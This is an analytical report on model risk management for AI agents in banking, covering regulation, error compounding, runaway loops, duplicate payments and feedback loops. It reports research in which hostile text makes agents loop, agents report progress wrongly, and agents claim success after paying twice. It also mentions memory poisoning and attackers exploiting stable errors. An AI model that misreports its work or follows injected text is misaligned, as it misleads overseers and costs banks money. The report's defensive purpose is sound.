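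In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because both are novel and changing quickly. They add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance omits. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents remain subject to the general risk management expectations that apply to any bank.

If the lending agent worked for an American bank, the guidance would apply to the credit model at step 4 but not to the language model that reads the bakery's turnover and supplies it to the credit model. A mistake by the language model can still make the credit model's output useless.

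In practice the boundary has been less sharp. According to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026, examiners were already assessing banks' AI under existing frameworks, including model risk management. The agencies had also promised a formal request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complained that, in the meantime, bankers had to work out how to handle agentic AI on their own.

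The OCC (2026) partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. It covers "super intelligence", the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Examiners may use it to supplement existing practices, including model risk management. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary, the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. American banks therefore have some idea what an examiner may ask about an agent, but no model risk guidance written for agents.

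### Whether an agent is a model

Britain and Canada define models more broadly. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, published supervisory statement SS1/23 in 2023. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit the remaining risk. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions issued the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025. The guideline covers models from design through review, deployment and monitoring to retirement.

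| Text | What counts as a model | Agents | Main scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 11-7 (2011, now withdrawn) | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | Written before they existed in this form | Banks generally |
| US, current guidance (April 2026) | A complex method of the same kind, excluding simple arithmetic and fixed rules | Excluded by name | Banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
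| UK, SS1/23 (in effect since May 2024) | A quantitative method whose inputs and outputs may be qualitative | Not named, but the definition can fit them | Banks with permission to calculate capital using their own models |
| Canada, E-23 (in effect from May 2027) | An application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, that turns data into results | Within the definition's reach | All federally regulated financial institutions |

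The definitions differ most on what counts as an output. The 2011 wording refers to quantitative estimates, which include a probability of default but not an approval letter. Under that wording, a bank could therefore have argued that its lending agent was ordinary software with a model inside it. That argument is harder to make in Britain, where an output may be qualitative, and harder still in Canada, where an output can be any "result".

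Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve System, consider an agent a model for the purposes of model risk management because its outputs drive consequential decisions. Their argument is persuasive as an account of why the discipline exists, but it fails as a reading of the current American text because the agencies have explicitly excluded agents. It also leaves open what the bank should validate. The language model is clearly a model, but an agentic banking system also includes instructions, tools, stored notes and permissions, any of which can cause a loss even when the language model works as well as before.

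### What changes when the output is an action

The size of a loss depends on what the agent is allowed to do as well as how often it is wrong. With a limit of £50,000 per loan, the lending agent could lend £500,000 a day on ten misread applications. If it only drafted recommendations, an underwriter would have a chance to notice the errors. If a manager raised the limit to £250,000, the agent could lend £2.5 million a day on the same number of misread applications, even though the model had not changed and last month's validation report still described it correctly.

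The OCC builds its framework around this point. It notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Steptoe lists seven factors that examiners may weigh, including how reversible the decision is and how much autonomy the system has, and observes that changing an agent's authority can change its risk even if the model stays the same. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples place real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the next one down. The lending agent would probably belong in both, since it decides alone on small loans and assists an underwriter on larger ones.

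Under traditional model risk management, institutions were already expected to validate a model more closely when more money depended on it. But an agent's role can change when someone edits a permission, without the project, budget and committee usually involved in changing how a credit score is used.

The agent may also handle the same application differently on two occasions. It might search the lending policy for "food businesses" on Monday and find the rule on seasonal income, then search for "bakeries" on Tuesday, miss the rule and approve a different amount. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and one different word early in a task can lead to a different tool call later. Validators therefore have to run each case several times and look at the spread of outcomes, which makes each test case more expensive.

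Suppliers can also change the models that banks use. The American agencies have long expected banks to validate the models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code or the data. A bank usually knows which version of a conventional vendor model it has, but a language model it reaches over the internet may change when the supplier updates it. If the bank tested its agent in March and the supplier replaces the model in June, the March results are for a system that is no longer in use. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC encourages banks to consider whether their contracts require advance notice of material changes. Such notice helps only if the bank has the time and staff to retest the agent before the change takes effect.

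The part of the system that a bank has validated may be small, as with the credit model that received the wrong turnover. Under the 2026 guidance, banks should assess risk in aggregate, including interactions and dependencies among models. But agents are outside its scope, so neither text covers the most important dependency in the bakery's case. Ordinary technical monitoring may not help either. National Law Review reports the OCC's concern that a system can run normally in technical terms while it takes harmful actions.

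Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) make similar observations in *The Agentic Regulator* but go much further, arguing that rating a model's risk, validating it once and reviewing it periodically are all ineffective for generative AI, because these systems learn continuously and behave in ways nobody can predict from their parts. They want software that checks each model within milliseconds, with further layers of oversight by the firm, the regulator and independent auditors.

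The criticism of periodic reviews is fair for an agent that handles 1,000 applications a day, since a quarterly review could arrive some 60,000 applications too late. Other parts of the argument go too far. SR 11-7 asked for continuing monitoring, not just a single validation, so the fault lies more in how banks applied it than in the text. Most language models also do not learn while a bank uses them. Between updates, only the memory and documents around them change, and a bank can log and test these even if it can't predict every combination.

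### Small errors over twelve steps

The eight rows in the table of the bakery's application conceal a larger number of operations. The agent has to read the form, extract turnover, extract debts, find the right policy, pick the passage that applies, look up its notes, fill in the inputs for two models, interpret both answers, decide and record the decision. Say there are twelve operations, that each is right 99% of the time, and that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. The probability that a whole application is free of errors is then

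0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

or 88.6%. Of 1,000 applications a day, about 114 contain at least one error. To get that down to ten, each operation would have to be right about 99.92% of the time, which allows one mistake in roughly 1,200.

Some of the agent's errors don't lead to bad loans, such as misspelling the bakery's name or overstating the turnover of a firm that would have qualified anyway. If one faulty application in five ends in the wrong decision, the bank makes about 23 wrong decisions a day. The calculation also assumes independence, which probably doesn't hold.

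Errors can be related within a single application. A bad scan makes it hard to read turnover, debts and account details all at once. In the extreme case all twelve operations fail together or not at all, and only 1% of applications contain errors. In general, if operation *i* fails with probability *q*ᵢ,

max(*q*ᵢ) ≤ *P*(at least one error) ≤ *q*₁ + *q*₂ + … + *q*₁₂

so the figure for this agent must lie between 1% and 12%. Independence gives 11.4%, close to the worst case. The average number of individual errors is 120 a day throughout this range. They are either spread thinly over many applications or concentrated in a few very bad ones, which a person would find easier to spot.

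Errors can also be related across applications, and this is more dangerous. Suppose that on 19 days in 20 each operation fails only 0.5% of the time, but on the remaining day, perhaps after a supplier's update, it fails 10.5% of the time. The average is still 1%. On a normal day about 58 applications contain an error. On the bad day 736 do. If all errors were independent, the daily count would stay between roughly 94 and 134 on about 95% of days, so a bank that planned on that basis would have nowhere near enough staff to sort out 736. (The trades of different institutions can be wrong together too, with effects on prices.)

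Checks can reduce these errors. If a final check catches 80% of the 114 faulty applications before the bank sends the approvals, 23 get through. If the check also wrongly stops 5% of the sound applications, staff must review about 135 applications a day, 44 of them sound. A second copy of the same language model might be a poorer checker, because it could misread the same scans in the same way. If it caught only 30% of the faulty applications, 80 would get through.

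| How errors and checks behave | Applications with an error that gets through, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent errors, no check | 114 |
| Never more than one error in an application | 120 |
| All twelve operations fail together | 10 |
| Good and bad days with the same average | 58 on most days, 736 on one day in 20 |
| Independent errors, check catches 80% | 23 |
| Independent errors, check catches 30% | 80 |

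Agents correct some errors without a separate check. If an agent enters an account number with a digit missing, the bank's system returns an error message and the agent can try again. It gets no error message if it misreads £480,000 as £840,000, because both are plausible figures for a business. An agent may therefore be good at recovering from errors that trigger a message but no better than before at catching those that lose money. The timing of a separate check also matters, because one that runs after a second agent has requested the loan payment can help the bank recover its money but can't stop the loan.

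The 99% figure is an assumption, and the true rate could be lower for some operations. Patlan and colleagues' fine-tuned model achieved 87.1% on one-step tasks, and at that rate an agent would complete all twelve steps correctly about 19% of the time. This is a poor guide to how a bank's agent would perform in 2026, because the model was small and suppliers have since released much stronger ones. Even so, it shows that a drop from 99% to 87% per step cuts the chance of completing all twelve steps from about 89% to 19%.

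A bank that measures its own agent also needs to know whether the errors repeat. If it runs every test case eight times and 90% of all runs are correct, the errors could be random or consistent. If each run independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the agent will get all eight runs right in only about 43% of cases. If the agent instead always fails the same 10% of cases, it will get all eight right in the other 90%. The bank can find and fix such consistent errors, but someone else can also find and exploit them.

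### A formula for expected harm

Nagaraj and Lee try to put the risk of agents on the same mathematical footing as the risk of loans. Their monograph is preliminary and represents only their own views. They start from the formula banks use for expected credit losses:

expected loss = *PD* × *LGD* × *EAD*

*PD* is the probability of default, *LGD* is the share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and *EAD* is the amount owed at that point. For the bakery, with a 3% probability of default, a £30,000 loan and, say, a 40% loss on default, the expected loss is £360. The agent's version replaces each factor:

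expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity of the harm × blast radius

The blast radius is how far the harm can reach. For one loan it is the amount lent, but if an agent could edit the lending policy, it would be every loan the bank made under the altered policy.

If a lending agent wrongly approves 1% of applications, loses 20% of the money on those loans, and lends £30,000 on average, the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.20 × £30,000, or £60 per application. At 1,000 applications a day, that is £60,000 a day. Multiplying averages is safe only if the factors are unrelated. Suppose half the applications are for £10,000 and the agent errs on 0.5% of them, while the other half are for £50,000, come with longer and messier accounts, and produce errors 1.5% of the time. The average error rate and loan size are unchanged, but the expected harm rises by a third, to £80 per application.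 Bankers call this wrong-way risk, which Nagaraj and Lee also cover.

A bank covers expected losses through the interest it charges, and holds capital against the much larger losses of an exceptionally bad year. Nagaraj and Lee argue that agents have no equivalent of capital. Capital works because the losses it covers are also in money, and a bank can make up lost money from later income. Money held in reserve can't retrieve customer records that an agent has sent to a stranger. The argument is weaker for the lending agent, though, because most of its errors lose money, and capital absorbs those losses as it would those from any other bad loan.

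Their most striking result concerns actions that nobody can undo. Against these, they prove, detecting the error afterwards or limiting the damage cannot bring the extreme losses within an acceptable bound, however much the bank spends. Only prevention can, for example by denying the agent the ability to take the action at all. A related result covers monitoring while the system runs. If irreversible events arrive at a constant rate Λ, the probability of at least one by time *T* is

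*P* = 1 − e^(−Λ*T*)

With Λ at 0.02 a year, that gives about 9.5% over five years. The quality of the monitoring does not appear in the formula.

Nagaraj and Lee explicitly exclude it by assumption. In the first result, they assume that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, and in the second, that the timing of that action does not depend on the monitoring. The conclusions follow almost immediately from these assumptions. The assumptions are realistic for blockchain transfers and leaked data, but less so for the bakery's loan. Between the approval and the payment, a second agent draws up a contract and the bakery has to sign it, so a reviewer has some time to intervene. A bank could create a similar delay for other actions by holding large payments for a few hours. The theorems are therefore most useful for sorting an agent's permissions by whether anything could still stop the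 action after the agent has chosen it.

The rest of the monograph deals with many agents that share one language model. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 1% chance a month of a faulty update that makes its lending agent approve bad loans. If the banks use unrelated models, the chance that all 20 fail in the same month is effectively zero. If they all use the same model and receive the same update, the chance is 1%. The average number of failures is 0.2 a month either way, so an examiner looking at one bank at a time would see no difference. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding more agents cannot reduce this shared risk, and recommend limiting dependence on any single model before something goes wrong.

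The reasoning about shared faults is sound, and familiar from credit, where a recession makes many borrowers default together. The size of the effect is unknown. Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numbers as illustrative and say that estimating the real ones from deployed systems is an unsolved problem. Two banks that use the same language model with different instructions, tools and limits may fail together less often than the simplest version of the argument implies. Without measurements, a supervisor can learn from the monograph what to worry about, but not how much a less concentrated market would be worth.

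It also revives the reverse stress test, an older technique that needs less data. A bank starts from a disaster and works back to what could have caused it. For the lending agent, the disaster might be £5 million of bad approvals in one day, which takes 100 loans at the £50,000 limit. Staff would then look for anything that could cause 100 similar mistakes before someone noticed, such as a supplier's update, an error in the lending policy or the false note about the broker. Nagaraj and Lee think this suits agents because nobody can list all the dangerous situations in advance.

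### Whether an error can be a threat

One objection to calling model risk a threat vector is that a threat normally involves someone who intends harm, and a misread bank statement involves no such intent. Grouping honest mistakes with attacks could also lead a bank to assign them to its security team, which knows how to keep intruders out but may know little about whether a credit model is suitable for bakeries.

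An attacker can exploit an error that an AI agent already makes, without poisoning any data. Suppose the lending agent overstates turnover whenever a statement has a certain unusual layout. If two honest applications a day have that layout, and each leads to a £50,000 loan on which the bank eventually loses 20%, the error costs the bank £20,000 a day. A criminal group that discovers the error can send 20 applications with that layout, borrow £1 million and repay nothing, without the agent becoming any less accurate.

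In general, if *x* is a type of application, *p*(*x*) the share of honest applications of that type and *L*(*x*) the average loss on one, the expected loss per honest application is

Σ *p*(*x*) *L*(*x*)

An attacker chooses *x*, so can aim for the largest *L*(*x*), however rare that type is among honest customers. The attacker also changes *L* itself by never intending to repay. Nagaraj and Lee make the same distinction for whole groups of agents. They treat a faulty update as a random shock, whereas in a deliberate attack the attacker chooses the quantities that chance would otherwise have set.

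The attacker still has to find the error, which isn't easy. An applicant usually learns only whether the bank approved the application, and dozens of test applications from connected firms might attract attention. Intermittent errors are harder to exploit than stable ones, but repeated attempts help. An error that occurs 10% of the time has an 88% chance of occurring at least once in 20 attempts. If many banks use the same commercial language model, an attacker may also be able to study it through an ordinary account without approaching a bank. As Nagaraj and Lee point out, the potential gain then grows with the number of institutions that share the weakness, while the effort needed to find it may not.

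The objection is right about the usual meaning of the words. In computer security, an error of this kind is a vulnerability, and the threat is the person who might exploit it. But model risk is also a threat in the broader sense of a route by which harm can reach a system, even when no such person exists. Whichever word a bank prefers, for each serious error it cannot fix at once, it needs to estimate both what the error costs when honest customers run into it by chance and what it would cost if someone sought it out. Conventional validation is designed to produce the first estimate (the £20,000), but the second (the £1 million) has to come from people who test the agent as a fraudster would.

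## Feedback loops that do not stop

When the lending agent misreads the bakery's turnover, it still reaches a decision, but it could also fail by never finishing the case. Suppose the credit model rejects the agent's request because a field is missing. The agent reads the error message, sends the same request again, gets the same message and repeats this all night. This is a non-terminating loop, a feedback loop in which an agent repeats calls or actions because no effective limit stops it. Even such a loop ends eventually, for example when the money runs out or someone switches off the server, but those are not effective limits.

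Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues at the consultancy Deloitte give two hypothetical examples from banking. A reconciliation agent, which checks that records agree, and a settlement agent, which completes trades, might keep triggering each other until trades are late across several desks. An agent that optimises a portfolio might run thousands of scenarios every few seconds and slow down other systems.

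### Telling a stuck agent from a busy one

Agents repeat themselves all the time, usually for good reason. Four things that the lending agent might do look similar in a log:

| What the agent does | What each pass adds | What to call it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads twelve monthly bank statements, one after another | A new month of figures | Useful repetition |
| Searches 60 policy documents for a rare rule on seasonal income | Usually nothing, but one fewer document to search | Slow progress |
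| Sends the credit model the same faulty request again and again | Nothing | Non-terminating loop |
| Approves a broker's applicants because it approved the broker's earlier ones | A finished case, and a note that makes the next approval likelier | Self-reinforcing loop |

In a self-reinforcing loop every task finishes on time, so a limit on turns would not catch it. The harm is in the decisions.

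The simplest way to detect a stuck agent is to count identical requests. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes software that fingerprints each tool call. If the same fingerprint appears three times, the software skips the call and warns the model. If it appears again, the software asks a person whether to continue. This could cause false alarms at a bank, where an agent waiting for a payment to clear may have good reason to repeat a request ten times. Counting identical requests would also miss an agent that changes one word in each fruitless search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends checking whether the last few passes changed anything measurable, which would catch the reworded searches. This requires someone to define progress for each task, for example as the number of fields completed on a loan file.

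Slow progress is harder to deal with. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) argues that a fixed number of steps suits neither easy cases nor hard ones, and that a token budget confuses the amount of computation further work takes with the value of that work. This is a fair objection, but a roughly chosen limit may do little harm. *Online Video Agent Harness for Long Video Understanding* (2026) tested several step limits on questions chosen because they tended to trap an agent in a loop. When the agent reached the limit, the software made it answer with whatever it had found, which eliminated endless runs at every setting. Accuracy was highest, at 43.8%, with a limit of 125 steps, but the differences between the limits were small enough to be due to chance.

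### Why the model's own signal is not a limit

Suppose the model has the same probability *p* of giving its finished answer, and so ending the loop, on every turn. The chance that the agent is still running after *n* turns is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 20%, that is about 1% after 20 turns and practically zero after 100. The loop would need no other limit if *p* stayed constant, but *p* may fall to almost zero when an agent is stuck and sees the same error message below a growing list of its own failed attempts. If this happened in one application in 1,000, the lending agent would start about one runaway loop a day, and a test on a few hundred applications could easily miss the problem.

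A bound of *T* turns works whatever happens to *p*:

number of turns = min(turns the model would take, *T*) ≤ *T*

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) gives a short proof that the loop it proposes always stops. A counter rises by one each round, the loop ends when the counter reaches a maximum, and no setting can switch off that check. The proof holds even if an attacker chooses everything the model writes.

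An exit that depends on the model has no such guarantee, and outsiders can influence when the model takes it. In *LoopTrap* (2026), hostile text made agents take 2.33 times as many steps on average. The figure was 3.06 for GPT-4o and 1.72 for Gemini 3 Pro, the most resistant model tested. Models also differ in how reliably they stop when there is no attacker. In the video experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 always finished, while Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes repeated fruitless tool calls until it ran out of room for more text.

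Developers often rely on the model's signal anyway. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) lists more than a dozen agent frameworks in which such signals help decide whether the agent continues. The researchers tested how well models can report their own progress on simulated customer-service tasks for a telecoms company. The model had to end each message to the customer with a tag naming the stage of the task. The researchers worked out the correct tag by replaying the conversation in a fresh copy of the simulation.

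Tags from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were correct nearly 90% of the time or more before the models had changed anything and after the task was complete, but only 6% to 12% of the time in between. After the researchers removed some formatting that their checker rejected, GPT-6 Astra's tags were correct at every point in the middle of a task, but at only 48.1% of points after completion. All its wrong tags after completion described finished work as unfinished.

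An agent whose loop relied on those tags could keep working on a task it had already completed. In this test, though, the tags did not control anything, and the model may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's problem was solved. Agents can also stop too early. In one run, a model declared its task done when the customer's connection had reached 27.5 megabits per second, although the task required at least 200. A limit on turns cannot prevent this error.

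### Missing limits in public code

Most frameworks let developers set a maximum number of turns. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program that analyses an agent's source code, without running it, to look for places where developers had left the limit out or put it where it had no effect.

The program first translates the code into a common description of model calls, tool calls, loops, stored text and limits. This step is necessary because the repetition is often not visible in the code. A developer may write one line that sends the model's output to a tool and another that sends the tool's output to the model, and the framework turns the two into a loop. The program then connects the elements of the description in a graph and searches for cycles, which are paths that lead back to where they started. It keeps a cycle if the agent can reach it and each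 pass costs money or adds to the stored text.

Finally, the program checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count. Neither does a limit on only part of the cycle. Suppose one agent drafts loan contracts and may take ten turns per draft, while a second agent reviews each draft and can reject it any number of times. Each rejection resets the drafting agent's turn count, so the cycle can continue indefinitely.

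Hou and colleagues applied the program to 6,549 public repositories of agent software. It found 340 suspicious cycles in 264 projects. A language model screened out all but 74, which two of the researchers then read independently. They confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The other six were real loops with limits that the program had missed, such as a framework's default maximum of three rounds.

| Pattern | Confirmed cases |
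|---|---|
| Retrying after an error, with no maximum | 17 |
| Calling tools for as long as the model asks for them | 16 |
| Agents talking to each other with no limit on turns | 14 |
| A workflow that leads back to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that set off the same process again | 7 |
| Agents that delegate to or evaluate one another | 5 |

One of the 68 was in a virtual assistant published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. The assistant sends the conversation to a language model, which should return either text or a tool call. If the model returns neither, the code adds the line "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and tries again. Retrying is sensible after one empty reply, but the code sets no limit on retries. If the model keeps returning nothing, the assistant keeps retrying, and the conversation it sends gets longer each time.

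The study shows that developers make this mistake in practice, including at a large technology company, but not how common it is at banks. The repositories were public Python projects built with one of eight frameworks, and a bank's own code may go through stricter review or no review of this kind. The researchers confirmed each case by reading the code, without running the agents. A bank might also have a limit that does not appear in the code, such as a spending cap on its account with the model's supplier.

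Hou and colleagues found an unlimited loop in 47 projects, 0.7% of the total, but neither that share nor the count of 68 measures how often the loops cause failures. One might fail to stop once in a million uses or once in ten. The program also misses some loops, and the researchers discovered seven more cases when they checked what two simpler methods had found. They deliberately left out agents that keep working without getting anywhere for reasons that appear only at run time, such as the agent that rewords the same fruitless search.

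### What a long loop costs

Each turn of a loop costs more than the last, because the model has to process the whole history again. If every turn adds *d* tokens, then over *n* turns the model processes

*d* + 2*d* + … + *nd* = *d* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

tokens. With 2,000 tokens added per turn, a normal task of ten turns takes 110,000 tokens. A loop of 500 turns takes 250.5 million. The loop has 50 times as many turns but processes more than 2,000 times as much text.

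At an illustrative price of £2 per million tokens, the loop costs about £500, or less if the supplier discounts recently processed text. One such loop a day would hardly matter to a bank that lends up to £50,000 at a time. A fault that sent all 1,000 daily applications into the same loop would cost £500,000 a day, though it would probably exhaust the bank's allowance with its supplier well before the cost got that high, holding up every other agent that uses the same model.

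The history in this example reaches a million tokens on the 500th turn. Many models would have reached their context limit earlier, which would have stopped the loop by accident. Summarising old text is a common improvement that removes this limit. If the software keeps the history below 100,000 tokens this way, the 500 turns take only about 48 million tokens, but the loop can continue forever. A limit of 50 turns would stop it after 2.55 million tokens, about 1% of the original figure.

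### Paying the same invoice twice

Loops are more dangerous when each pass changes something outside the agent. Suppose an agent pays a supplier's £10,000 invoice. The payment system sends the money, but its confirmation is lost and the agent's request times out. The agent tries again, and the supplier receives another £10,000. If the confirmations keep getting lost and the agent retries five times, the bank pays £60,000 in total.

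The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that stays the same for every attempt at the same payment. The payment system carries out the first request with a given key. For any later request with that key, it returns the original result without sending the money again. The bank therefore pays the £10,000 only once, however often the agent retries.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request details and a time window. All attempts at one action are supposed to share that key. If a bank's software instead recomputed the key for each attempt, a retry in the next time window would get a new key and pay again. Two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier within one window would get the same key, and the second would never go out. A key based on the invoice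 number avoids both problems.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat an action by mistake. The experiment used nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, e-mail and software deployment. Li made requests fail in various ways and compared the agent's report with a record of what had really happened. The results for the six strongest models depended heavily on the type of fault:

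| What happened to the request | Runs in which the agent duplicated the action |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The stronger models did well in the first case because they checked whether the action had already happened before retrying. Two weaker models duplicated the action in 18% of those runs. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, so the agent sent a second request and both took effect.

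Li proves that better checking cannot solve this problem unless the agent knows how long a request can remain in transit. Whether a payment request has vanished or is merely late, the agent sees a timeout and then no payment on the account. If the request has vanished, the agent must eventually send it again or the invoice stays unpaid. If the request is late and still hasn't arrived by then, the agent will also send it again and pay twice. Waiting helps if delays are short and predictable. When every late request arrived after 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right outcome 99% of the time, but when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so only 84% of the time.

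Keys worked much better. When Li made every service accept them, four of the models used them in 98% of runs without any other change, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had sent its first request without a key or had invented a new one for the retry. A bank can prevent this by having ordinary software attach the key instead of the agent. But when software automatically resent every failed request before the model saw the failure, the share of runs in which each action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

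The 56% and 74% come mostly from actions such as sending an e-mail or opening a ticket, for which the simulated services did not accept keys, so they are not error rates for payments. The billing service did accept keys, and for actions with that option the stronger models' duplicate rate was only 1.5%, even when the failed request had gone through or was about to. A bank's exposure therefore depends a good deal on whether the tools it gives its agents accept keys. The experiment's instructions also told the agents to do everything exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates that a check could have prevented rose from 12% to 22%.

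A bank needs both a key and a limit on turns. A key does not stop a loop, and if the agent draws up a new payment on each pass, every payment gets a new key and goes through. A limit on turns does not prevent duplicates, since an agent limited to 20 turns could still pay the same invoice several times before reaching the limit. The bank also should not rely on the agent to report duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

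### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The best-documented runaway loop in finance did not involve AI. It happened at Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) begins its account with software that Knight had stopped using nine years before the incident.

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller orders for the market. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counting step to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

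In July 2012 Knight Capital installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the programme opened on 1 August, orders that reached that server switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more orders.

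The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. It lost more than $460 million. Knight later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2013).

Knight had some warning. Between about 8 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The unexplained shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power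 Peg as well.

Much of this could happen with an agent. The $2 million limit resembles the limits that Hou and colleagues rejected because those limits did not cover the loop. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A bank could likewise compare the payments an agent sends with the invoices it receives.

Knight is a poor guide in other respects. An agent has to wait for a language model on every turn. At five seconds a turn, an agent that made a £10,000 payment each time would make 540 payments in 45 minutes, worth £5.4 million. That is serious, but staff would have more time to react than Knight's had. Hundreds of agents with the same fault would narrow that difference. Knight's router also followed fixed rules, so a single test of Power Peg after the 2005 change could have exposed the fault, whereas an agent may pass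 the same test ten times and get stuck on the eleventh.

Knight's router and an AI agent also differ in the information they receive. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information, which would have stopped the trades. An agent usually receives the results of its actions as text, but it can still misread them or try again.

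## Feedback loops in which past decisions become evidence

A self-reinforcing loop, in which past decisions become evidence for similar future ones, can run for months before anyone notices, whereas Knight Capital's losses were obvious within an hour. The false note about the broker started such a loop through deliberate poisoning, but the lending agent can also start one by itself.

### How a rejection becomes a precedent

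Suppose five food van owners apply for loans in January. Their takings fell in November and December, as they do every year, and the agent mistakes the seasonal dip for a sign that the businesses are failing. It rejects all five and writes a note on each that reads "food van, falling income, declined".

In February a sixth food van applies, with steadier takings. The agent searches its memory for similar cases and finds five, all rejections. The notes record only the agent's own decisions, but they can easily be mistaken for the bank's policy on food vans. The agent gives them some weight, rejects the application and writes a sixth note, so the seventh applicant faces six precedents. Nothing in the later notes shows that they all result from one mistake in January.

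Mishra and colleagues warn that errors can also compound within a single task, but the notes on food vans outlast the task.

Precedents can also make the agent too generous, as they did with the broker's applicants. A bank discovers those mistakes when borrowers stop paying, but it usually doesn't find out which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### What the bank never learns

Researchers call this the selective labels problem: a bank's own decisions determine which outcomes it can see. Let *A* be 1 if the agent approves an application and 0 if it rejects it, and let *Y* be 1 if the applicant would default on the loan. The bank sees *Y* only when *A* is 1. It can therefore estimate

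*P*(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 1)

from its own loans, but not *P*(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 0).

Suppose the agent approves 60 of 100 loan applications from food van owners, and two of the borrowers default. Had the bank lent to all 100, the default rate would have been 2% if all 40 rejected owners had repaid and 42% if none had. The bank's records are consistent with either figure. They show a default rate of 3.3% on approved loans, which looks like careful lending. If the agent then approves only 20 of the next 100 applications and none of those borrowers default, its record looks even better.

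The problem extends beyond lending. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) points out that hiring algorithms get feedback only on the people a firm hired, and it expects similar trouble in college admissions and loans. A bank might learn a little from rejected applicants who borrow elsewhere if a credit agency records how they repay, though the other lender's terms may differ. It could also approve a few applicants whom the agent would reject, accepting some bad loans in exchange for the information.

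### Blocked payments recorded as fraud

When a lender rejects an applicant, it has no loan outcome to record. A fraud system can create a worse problem by recording a false outcome where the real one is missing.

Suppose 1,000 payments of a certain type pass through a bank each month, and 50 are fraudulent. An agent blocks the 100 that look most suspicious, 40 of which are fraudulent, and records all 100 as fraud. Victims report the ten frauds it missed. The bank's records now show 110 frauds instead of 50.

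If the agent takes that as its guide and blocks 110 payments the next month, it might catch 41 frauds and miss nine. The records would then show 119 frauds, made up of the 110 blocked payments and the nine missed frauds. The number of blocked payments rises each month by the number of frauds the agent missed the month before, and stops rising only when the agent misses none. By then it may be blocking many honest customers, all recorded as fraudsters.

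A bank can avoid much of this by asking customers whether they meant to make the payment, as the bank did in the earlier example of staged payments. However, some honest customers will not reply, or will pay another way. If the bank treats a missing reply as fraud, the loop continues for those customers.

### A simple model of the loop

Whether such a loop dies down or runs away depends on how strongly one period's errors affect the next. The following model is an illustration and not a description of any real bank. Let *e*ₜ be the excess rejection rate for food vans in month *t*, meaning the percentage points by which the agent rejects more of them than it would if it judged each case correctly. Then

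*e*ₜ₊₁ = *g* *e*ₜ + *d*

where *d* is the excess that the agent would produce each month without any precedents, for example by misreading seasonal income, and *g* is the share of this month's excess that carries over into the next. If *g* is below 1, the excess settles where *e*ₜ₊₁ equals *e*ₜ, which is at

*e* = *d* / (1 − *g*)

With *d* at one percentage point and no excess at the start, the model gives these figures:

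| *g* | Excess after 10 months | After 20 months | After 40 months | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 points | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 points |
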